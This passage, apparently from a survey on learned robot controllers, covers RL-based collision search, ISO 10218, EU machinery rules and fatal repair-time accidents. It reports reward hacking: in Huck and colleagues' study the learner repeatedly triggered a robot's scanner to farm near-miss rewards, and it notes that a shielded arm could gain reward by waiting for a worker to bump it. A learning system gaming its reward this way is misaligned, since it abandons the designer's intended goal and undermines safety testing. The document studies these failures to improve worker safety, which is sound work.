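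Andersson and Kara deliberately left part of the arm's path outside the zones. In an early version, the learner found a hazard they hadn't planned, the heavy counterweight that swings behind the arm. After they protected the area around the base, the learner went to the gap they had left and waited there for the arm.

They then extended the stop zone to cover the whole path. After about three hours of training, the learner still found collisions in which the simulated worker stepped into the zone too late for the arm to stop before contact. The worker hit the robot's base from three of the four starting points and the tool from the fourth. Given such a result, an integrator could enlarge the zone by the distance a person covers while the arm stops. The formula in ISO 13855 is meant to ensure this margin.

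The search worked poorly when the cell changed. Andersson and Kara added a stop zone over the place where collisions usually happened, but the trained worker walked there anyway. When they moved the arm's path, the worker waited at the old spot. The learner had memorised a location instead of learning how the person, the zones and the arm relate to each other, so each new layout would need new training.

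Andersson and Kara's most useful negative result came from a replica of a real ABB station where the person and the arm share only a small strip of floor. The learner occasionally hit the arm during training, then settled on a behaviour that produced no collisions. Someone who looked only at the final result might have concluded that the station was safe. The replica can't show whether the real station was dangerous either, because Andersson and Kara estimated the arm's path from videos and left out the lights that tell the worker when to enter.

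### Restarts instead of collisions

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, used the same approach on a mobile robot that carries parts through a car factory. The robot's controller uses ceiling cameras to predict the worker's movement and plans around it. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot if anything comes too close. The learner controlled the worker's turning rate and walking speed, which could reach 1.5 metres per second. Collisions didn't count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

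The reward came from a risk score:

- 100 · (1 + v_H v_R / (v_H,max v_R,max)) for a collision
- e^(−d) if the robot is moving but hasn't touched the worker
- 0 otherwise

Here v_H and v_R are the speeds of the worker and the robot, and d is the distance between them in metres. A collision at full speed scores 200, and each step at 1.25 metres from a moving robot scores 0.29.

In the first version, the learner received this score at every step. It often made the worker walk in front of the robot, trigger the scanner, step back so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until the time limit. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer intended. A collision ended the sequence, so the learner received no more of the small rewards after it. Before discounting, about 350 steps at 1.25 metres earn as much as the least severe collision.

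Huck and colleagues first ended any sequence in which the worker stayed in the scanner's field for too long, but this solved only part of the problem. They then gave a single reward at the end, equal to the highest risk score in the sequence. Rewards for repeated near misses no longer accumulated, and they saw no further reward hacking. The average computing time fell by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the set-up.

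Andersson and Kara had run into a similar problem. In an early version, the worker lost 10 points on each step and gained 10,000 divided by its distance in millimetres from the arm's tool. Within a metre of the tool, it gained points overall by standing still, even if the arm had stopped. They later capped the closeness reward at 0.5 per step. With their discount factor of 0.995, collecting that maximum forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.995) = 100, which is never more than the reward for a collision.

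With the single final reward, the search found more collisions than a randomly walking worker did in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the original reward. One collision revealed a gap between the areas covered by the robot's scanners.

The method that found more collisions didn't always find more types of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into nine types, based on features such as direction and speed. In one set-up, where the robot approached from behind and had the larger scanner field, the search with the final reward found five types, while random walking found seven. It makes sense to run both, since a reward-guided search can keep returning to the same flaw.

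Neither study tested a learned controller, but the method should work for one, because the search only needs to run the controller in a simulator and observe what happens. A collision that an engineer can reproduce on the real cell proves that the cell has a flaw, but a search that finds no collisions may have missed a flaw.

### What ISO 10218 requires

A factory needs evidence of safety that holds even if a search misses some flaws. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, therefore relies on safety functions with specified reliability. The 2025 edition states requirements for these functions that the previous edition only implied, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

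Part 1 covers the robot itself. It divides robots into Class I and Class II, which have different requirements for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*). For Class I robots, it specifies how to measure the maximum force the arm can exert.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished cell. It has sections on safety functions such as monitoring speed limits, preventing unexpected restarts and checking that a stopped robot stays still. A binding annex sets out how well safety functions must perform. Another annex gives guidance on stations where people load parts by hand, as the worker does at the turntable.

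The standard recognises two main principles for applications that people share with robots. Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures*, call them separation and contact limiting. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) applies separation, and power and force limiting (PFL) applies contact limiting. The standard's annex on separation distances is binding, while its annex on contact limits is for guidance.

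None of the headings in Part 2 mentions machine learning, and the requirements for safety functions apply regardless of how the robot plans its path. But ISO counts the task program as part of the robot application. A learned policy replaces at least some of that program, so an integrator who retrains the policy should probably review the risk assessment.

Novak and colleagues describe how integrators assess risk today. They list foreseeable hazards and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid harm and how likely the event is. They then add safeguards, starting with the highest risks, and repeat the assessment because each safeguard changes the cell. The rating tables differ between companies, so two integrators can reach different results for the same hazard.

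Novak and colleagues also trained a learner to propose the safeguards. For one simulated workstation, it chose a fence on the robot's right side and a zone that limits the tool's speed throughout the movement. They present this as a feasibility test, and they had to tune the balance between risk, cycle time and floor space by hand. Such a proposal still needs the same assessment as an engineer's.

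The standard excludes hazards from the movement of mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). The machine-tending robots and the parts carrier that Huck and colleagues tested would therefore need other standards to cover collisions while driving.

### A safety function outside the policy

To meet the separation requirement without certifying the policy, the integrator of the turntable cell could add a certified scanner and a safety controller that slows or stops the arms if the worker comes too close. The policy would be unable to change the controller's settings or switch it off.

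The argument for the worker's safety then doesn't depend on the policy. An engineer can retrain the policy without proving again that the scanner works, as long as the arms' maximum speed, load and stopping time stay within the limits that the safety controller assumes. Engineers can check and post-process a path from RoboBallet before production, but a policy that reacts to a worker needs a safeguard that operates while the arms are moving.

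Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a more elaborate arrangement, which the German research institute developed for the Japanese company Hitachi. A simulated arm learned to carry a cube to a target while a worker entered its workspace in different ways. The researchers started from a list of general AI risks, identified those that applied to this arm, and chose a countermeasure for each. Together, the countermeasures form an "AI Safety Envelope", a layer of protection, monitoring and checks around the learned planner.

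Fraunhofer IKS tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them worked better than any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable but doesn't publish the rates. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the upper bound on the simulated failure rate would be about 1 in 3,300, which is far too high for a cell that makes a thousand movements a day.

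Fraunhofer IKS doesn't describe the envelope as certified, so a factory would still need to show that the envelope's checks are reliable enough or add a conventional safety controller. The same applies to Thumm and Althoff's shield, whose proof holds only if its assumptions about tracking, braking and human speed are correct.

### European rules from January 2027

In the European Union, a robot cell must also meet legal requirements before it goes into service. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* notes that the EU kept this date when it amended its AI rules in 2026.

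The amendment changed which law governs AI in machines. Under the original AI Act, an AI system that served as a machine's safety component could fall under two sets of obligations, according to the law firm Cooley. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), removes this overlap. It moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*), so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

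The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise this as a two-year limbo. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime (Taylor Wessing, 2026), but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. A robot cell with a learned safety monitor would also need to keep a record of such failures, so that investigators could tell a sensor fault from a mistake by the network.

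The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to take part in assessing any component that performs a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear how this rule applies to a network that stops learning before delivery.

A policy that only moves the arms, while a conventional controller handles safety, probably isn't a safety component. A network that decides when to stop the robot, as in Kim and colleagues' motor cell, is much closer to what the rule describes. Ståhl and Romani warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

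### Should the policy itself be certified?

One reason to certify the policy itself is that an external safeguard stops the robot in some situations that the policy would have handled safely. The shield from 2022 reduced an arm's motion by about 40 per cent in close work with people. If engineers could rely on the policy, they might be able to use smaller safety distances.

Stopping can also be the wrong response, for instance when an arm is in the path of the rotating table or pressing on a hand. In tasks that involve touching people, a simple distance monitor can't distinguish a gentle handover from a collision, so safety depends more on how the policy behaves.

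Certification is also more realistic for some policies than for others. Pelosi and colleagues' policy is a table, so an engineer could check every entry against a written rule, such as never moving into the cube that contains the worker's hand. The check would prove that the table follows the rule, but not that the camera assigns the hand to the right cube.

A network that sets joint speeds from continuous measurements has far too many possible inputs for such a check. Testing can't replace it, because that would take millions of trials without a failure. According to Fraunhofer IKS, AI functions can't currently guarantee the reliability needed for safe operation.

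Even a perfect policy would still need a separate safety function, because the policy can't stop an arm whose brake has failed or react to a person its camera doesn't detect. For an arm near people, the case for certifying the safety function first is therefore much stronger. The policy still needs thorough testing, since a scanner that protects the worker doesn't stop the two arms from hitting each other or the fixtures.

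## Which hazards have the studies left unaddressed?

Research on learned controllers has concentrated on a few of the hazards in a robot cell, and accident records suggest that some of the others matter just as much. For example, a scanner that can stop a robot arm before it reaches a worker can't keep a casting from slipping out of the gripper, or protect a technician who is behind a machine, out of the scanner's view, when a colleague restarts the cell.

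### Ten studies and eleven hazards

The two tables below show how ten of the main studies handle eleven hazards. "Guaranteed" means the study gives an argument that the hazard can't occur as long as the study's stated assumptions hold. "Discouraged" means the learner loses reward when the hazard occurs. "Excluded" means the hazard couldn't arise in the set-up or the learner couldn't cause it, for example because nobody was present or another controller moved the arms. A dash stands for "not reported", meaning there is no clear basis for any other label.

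| Study | Robot hits robot | Robot hits fixture | Robot hits person | Harm while learning on hardware | Excessive force in intended contact | Dropped workpiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicksch and colleagues, two arms and 16 pins | Discouraged | Discouraged | Excluded | Excluded | – | – |
| Lai and colleagues, RoboBallet | Discouraged | Discouraged | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
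| Abdul Hameed and colleagues, curiosity | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jungbluth and colleagues, job-shop arms | Excluded | – | Excluded | Excluded | – | – |
| Four welding robots with a formal model | Guaranteed | – | Excluded | Excluded | – | Excluded |
| Kiemel and Kröger, braking filter | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Thumm and Althoff, shield | Excluded | Partly excluded | Guaranteed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
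| Disassembly arms beside a hand | Excluded | – | Discouraged | Excluded | Discouraged | – |
| Mulkana and colleagues, ContactRL | Excluded | – | Discouraged | Excluded | Discouraged | – |
| *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* | Discouraged | Discouraged | – | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

| Study | Deadlock | Sensor failure | Changed layout | Exploited reward | Restart after a stop |
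|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicksch and colleagues, two arms and 16 pins | Discouraged | – | – | – | – |
| Lai and colleagues, RoboBallet | Discouraged | Excluded | Discouraged | – | – |
| Abdul Hameed and colleagues, curiosity | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jungbluth and colleagues, job-shop arms | Discouraged | – | – | Discouraged | – |
| Four welding robots with a formal model | Discouraged | – | – | – | – |
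| Kiemel and Kröger, braking filter | Discouraged | Excluded | Guaranteed | – | Guaranteed |
| Thumm and Althoff, shield | Excluded | Excluded | – | – | Guaranteed |
| Disassembly arms beside a hand | Excluded | – | – | – | – |
| Mulkana and colleagues, ContactRL | Excluded | – | – | – | – |
| *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash in the table does not show that a robot cell is dangerous. Abdul Hameed and colleagues have a dash in every column, but their paper is about scheduling, and the industrial computer that coordinates their robots may well have interlocks that they saw no need to describe.

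Some of the other labels were hard to decide. RoboBallet's simulator freezes an arm before any collision, but a physical arm can't stop instantly, so only the penalty counts here. Mulkana and colleagues claim a guarantee on force, but it depends on how far the person's hand gives way. The braking filter's guarantee holds after a layout change only if someone updates the filter's model of the cell.

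None of the ten studies guarantees that the arms will avoid both each other and people, although the turntable cell needs both guarantees. None describes a measure against dropped workpieces, partly because many of the learners carried nothing. The studies cover collisions much more than faults, repairs and restarts. Dashes fill 34 of the 50 entries in the second table, compared with 18 of 60 in the first.

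### Five sources of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) traces accidents in machine learning to five problems, which help to explain this pattern. Rewarding the wrong thing can lead to harmful side effects or to reward hacking. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows what the right behaviour is but cannot check it often enough. Even with a correct reward, the learner may do harm while exploring or when conditions differ from those in training.

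A collision penalty addresses a side effect the designer has thought of. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Penalising a broken vase is easy, but a room contains many other things a robot could damage. At the turntable, an arm could pull a coolant hose loose, scratch a finished casting or shake a clamp open, and a penalty for collisions between modelled shapes might cover none of these. A shield has the same limitation, because it enforces only the constraints someone has written down.

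One general solution is to penalise any change to the surroundings. But if the arm lost reward whenever the cell differed from its initial state, it would have an incentive to stop the worker from loading castings. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

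Even when the designer penalises a side effect, other terms in the reward can outweigh the penalty. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling*, Müller studied mobile robots using a reward that subtracts 1 for a collision and 0.01 per time step for each idle station. Before discounting, one collision therefore lowers the reward as much as one idle station does over 100 steps, or ten idle stations over 10 steps. *Learning Multi-agent Multi-machine Tending by Mobile Robots* (2024) tested the effect of such terms by removing them one at a time. Output generally fell, but so did collisions, except when the researchers removed the time penalty. Terms that make robots more productive can therefore also make them collide more often.

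Reward hacking is a routine problem in this field. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues' formal definition: a reward function is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. In one of the book's examples, a drone rewarded for providing users with signal coverage hovers near them until its battery is dangerously low. The book recommends recording real performance measures separately from the reward. In the turntable cell, these might be finished castings, near misses and safety stops per shift.

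A shield limits the damage a robot can do by exploiting a flaw in its reward, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit that flaw. The shielded arm, for example, could still gain reward by waiting for the worker to bump into it.

Safe exploration is the best covered of the five problems. At least nine of the ten studies trained in simulation, so the early, random movements couldn't hurt anyone. The problem returns if the learner continues to train in the factory. Kunert et al., in *Robot Control for an Assembly Cell*, also train offline, but note that their algorithm could in principle keep adapting during certain time windows in operation. A braking filter would still protect the arms, but a policy that relies only on a penalty would have to learn from real collisions.

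The studies protect against some changes in conditions but not others. RoboBallet trained on random layouts, and the braking filter works in a new layout once its model is correct. Smaller changes can also matter. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, the machine-tending robots drifted slightly off their heading both in simulation and on hardware, and a simulated collision could turn a robot. A repair changes much more at once, because a person may be behind the fence, a sensor may be unplugged and an arm may be halfway through a movement.

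None of the mechanisms solves the oversight problem. A simulator can check for contact thousands of times a second, but it can't determine whether a movement would startle the worker or whether a grip is secure enough for an oily casting. An experienced engineer could judge both, but couldn't review every step of a million episodes. Inspecting a finished RoboBallet path comes closest to solving the problem, but it works only if the path stays fixed afterwards.

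### Risks to the robot and risks to others

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a review of safe reinforcement learning, found a similar imbalance in the wider field. It examined 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022, identified 178 risk factors, such as falling into a hole or crashing into an obstacle, and classified each by its main victim. In 148 cases (83 per cent), this was the learner itself, which was damaged or kept from its goal. The other 30 mainly threatened people, other agents or the surroundings.

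The review also sorted risks by how often they occur. It found none with a probability below 1 per cent, though it couldn't assign a frequency to 35 of the 178. Accidents in factory cells are usually far less likely than 1 per cent. If the turntable cell makes 1,000 transfers a day, a 1 per cent risk per transfer would mean ten incidents a day, too many to keep the cell running.

This checks only the general pattern, not the individual entries in the tables. The review covers finance, medicine and simple grid worlds as well as robots, and 67 of its risk factors have no real-world consequences. But the explanation probably applies to robot cells too. A collision that ends the task lowers the learner's return, so it is easy to include in the reward. An injury to a technician during a repair can be included only if the designer puts a technician in the simulation.

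Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest eleven questions for finding missing risks before training. Three of them are whether there are other acting entities that the learner should protect, whether its sensors could be imprecise, and whether the initial conditions will ever be different. For the turntable cell, these would bring up the technician, the unplugged sensor and the restart.

### Accidents during repairs

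*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports submitted to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

A fatal accident can happen while a cell is running as intended. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes one such case based on OSHA's official record. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor. The employee then wanted to watch the three robots move and confirm that the problem was fixed, and told the operator to restart the equipment. The first two cycles passed safely,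 but during the third, the employee stepped into one robot's pod. The robot's arm came down on the employee's head and pressed it against a jig, where a probe pierced the skull.

The account mentions neither machine learning nor a malfunction. A collision penalty or a filter that keeps robot arms apart would not have helped, because neither accounts for a person inside the cell. A shield that tracked the employee might have stopped the robot if its sensors covered that spot.

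A learned policy may not repeat the same motion every cycle, so a technician who has watched two cycles can predict the third less reliably than with a robot running a fixed program.

Other accidents began in a similar way. In June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine at a car-parts plant in Alabama. According to the *Decision and Order* of OSHRC, the commission that reviews OSHA's citations, several employees, including two supervisors, entered the cell to find the cause. A robot arm started unexpectedly and struck a 20-year-old operator who had worked at the plant for about three months. She died the next day. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) reports that the commission later upheld the citations and the company had to pay $1.3 million in penalties.

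SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a fatal restart in December 2024. An 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. While he was cleaning, a coworker who didn't know he was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old.

Sometimes the repair itself sets the robot moving. Michigan State University describes a worker who was cleaning sensors in a press while the robot was still in automatic mode. When he handled a sensor connector, the arm moved forward, struck him in the back and pushed him against the open die. In a case from OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics*, an employee freeing a jammed robot arm tripped an electric eye. The arm started its cycle, hit the employee's arm and injected it with grease.

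A learned policy could receive the same kind of false signal, because its observations include sensor readings. If a technician unplugs the sensor on a fixture and the controller reads the missing signal as "empty", the policy may send a casting there, and an action mask based on the same reading would allow it.

Neither these cases nor the titles in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* show what share of robot accidents happen during repairs. The OSHA list contains 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, but one of those deaths was from natural causes, and some of the injuries came from other equipment. The individual records do show that people have repeatedly been killed during troubleshooting and restarts, and research on learned controllers hardly addresses either.

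### Does a fenced cell need people in the model?

Leaving people out of the learner's model can be the right choice. If a gate interlock cuts power to the arms before anyone can reach them, the policy never has to react to a person. Adding people to its observations would make training harder, and the integrator might then rely on a network for a job that a certified switch does better. The "Excluded" labels for RoboBallet and the welding robots are therefore not criticisms, as long as the finished cell has an interlocked fence.

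This reasoning fails when the fence doesn't keep people away from moving robots. A CDC report describes a die-casting worker who had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks before his death. He apparently climbed over, through or around a safety rail that enclosed only two sides of the robot's working range. The entrance in the rail had an interlock, but he didn't enter that way, and no other presence sensor was operating.

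An interlock can also fail to detect a person inside the cell, because it only senses whether the door is closed. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed the interlocked door from within. The robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

The studies are also weak on hazards from neighbouring robots. Michigan State University investigated the death of a technician in a row of three connected cells, where the robots from the outer cells could both reach into the middle one. Programmed doors were supposed to keep both robots from entering it at the same time. Like the zone interlock at the turntable, this protects the robots from each other, but a technician in the middle cell needs protection from both.

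The learner can also influence how often people enter the cell, which makes a deadlock a safety problem as well as a loss of production. Suppose the turntable cell makes 1,000 transfers a day and one in 500 ends in a jam or deadlock that someone has to clear by hand. That means two entries a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. A policy that jams twice as often doubles the number of times a technician depends on the gate, the lock and the restart procedure, even if it never moves an arm dangerously.

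### When standing still is dangerous

The shields described earlier rely on a state in which the robot will remain safe, which Thumm and colleagues call an invariably safe state. For an arm near a person, the shields use a complete stop as that state. Stopping is sensible for an empty gripper in open space, but it can be unsafe if the arm is holding something or pressing on someone.

Suppose the left arm is carrying a 5-kilogram casting 1 metre above the worker's foot when the shield stops it. If the emergency stop also cuts power to a gripper that needs power to stay closed, the casting falls. It lands with an energy of

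E = mgh = 5 × 9.81 × 1 ≈ 49 joules

This is about 160 times the 0.30 joules that ContactRL's shield allows for a moving gripper. A gripper held closed by a spring would avoid this problem, but a robot that handles liquids needs a different solution, because hot metal can still burn someone after the arm stops. OSHA's *Employee killed when burned by robotic hot metal pourer* describes a foundry robot that unexpectedly stopped while pouring molten aluminium in 1996, before the fatal burn.

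A robot arm can also keep crushing someone after it stops. In July 1984, coworkers in Michigan found a 34-year-old man pinned between the back of a die-casting robot and a steel safety pole. The robot had stalled but was still pressing on him, according to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985). The pole was a safety measure meant to restrict the arm's movement, but it created the pinch point where he was trapped. Brakes that lock an arm in position can also keep a person pinned.

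Freeing a trapped person can be difficult. In a case recorded by Michigan State University, a transfer robot pinned a technician, and coworkers couldn't move it with the teach pendant. In the accident at the press, an employee told the police that backing the robot off by hand required a code. A cell therefore needs a way to release the robot arm without relying on the policy, and everyone on the shift needs to know how to use it. Releasing the brakes is not always safe, because the arm may sink under its own weight.

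Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends defining approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot may end an interrupted action. At the turntable, the arm might finish lowering a casting if nobody is near, hold it still if the worker is close, and back off slowly if a force sensor shows it is pressing on something. The integrator would have to check each exit separately, because backing away from one person could trap another.

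Gill-Lakhowal also suggests withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random moments and comparing the robot's response with the approved plan. Researchers could easily add this test to the simulations they already run. An engineer could interrupt 1,000 simulated transfers at random points and record how often the arm drops the casting, blocks the rotating table or ends up in a position that would trap a person.

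### Starting again

Simulated stops are very different from real ones. In RoboBallet's simulator, Lai and colleagues pause an arm for half a second at each target, to represent the work done there, and for a tenth of a second if it would otherwise collide. Both pauses end automatically, and nobody enters the cell during them.

After a real stop, a technician may have moved a casting, pushed an arm aside or replaced a sensor. The controller's list of occupied fixtures may then be wrong, and an arm may still hold a zone it no longer occupies. The policy may also be in a situation that was absent from its training, because most training episodes begin from a tidy reset. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues counted 178 risk factors, of which only six concern random starting states.

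During repairs, workers usually protect themselves by lockout. They disconnect the energy supply, and each fits a personal lock that only its owner removes. In the transfer robot case, the technician had not put his lock on the gate key. If the cell has a learned controller, an operator who can see the whole cell should start it deliberately after the last lock is removed. A conventional program should then remeasure the positions of the arms and castings and move the arms slowly to a known pose before the policy takes over.

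The restart guarantees in the table cover only stops that the braking filter or Thumm and Althoff's shield triggered itself. After such a stop, the system lets the arm continue once a new check succeeds. This works well when a worker reaches over the turntable and pulls back, provided that the sensors still detect the worker.

Restarting automatically once the sensors no longer detect an object would be unsafe after a repair. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a driverless vehicle that stopped in a warehouse in 2015 because its sensors had detected an object. A worker probably tried to remove a piece of plastic from its forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was likely kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensor's path. When the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed automatically and the forks came down and crushed him.
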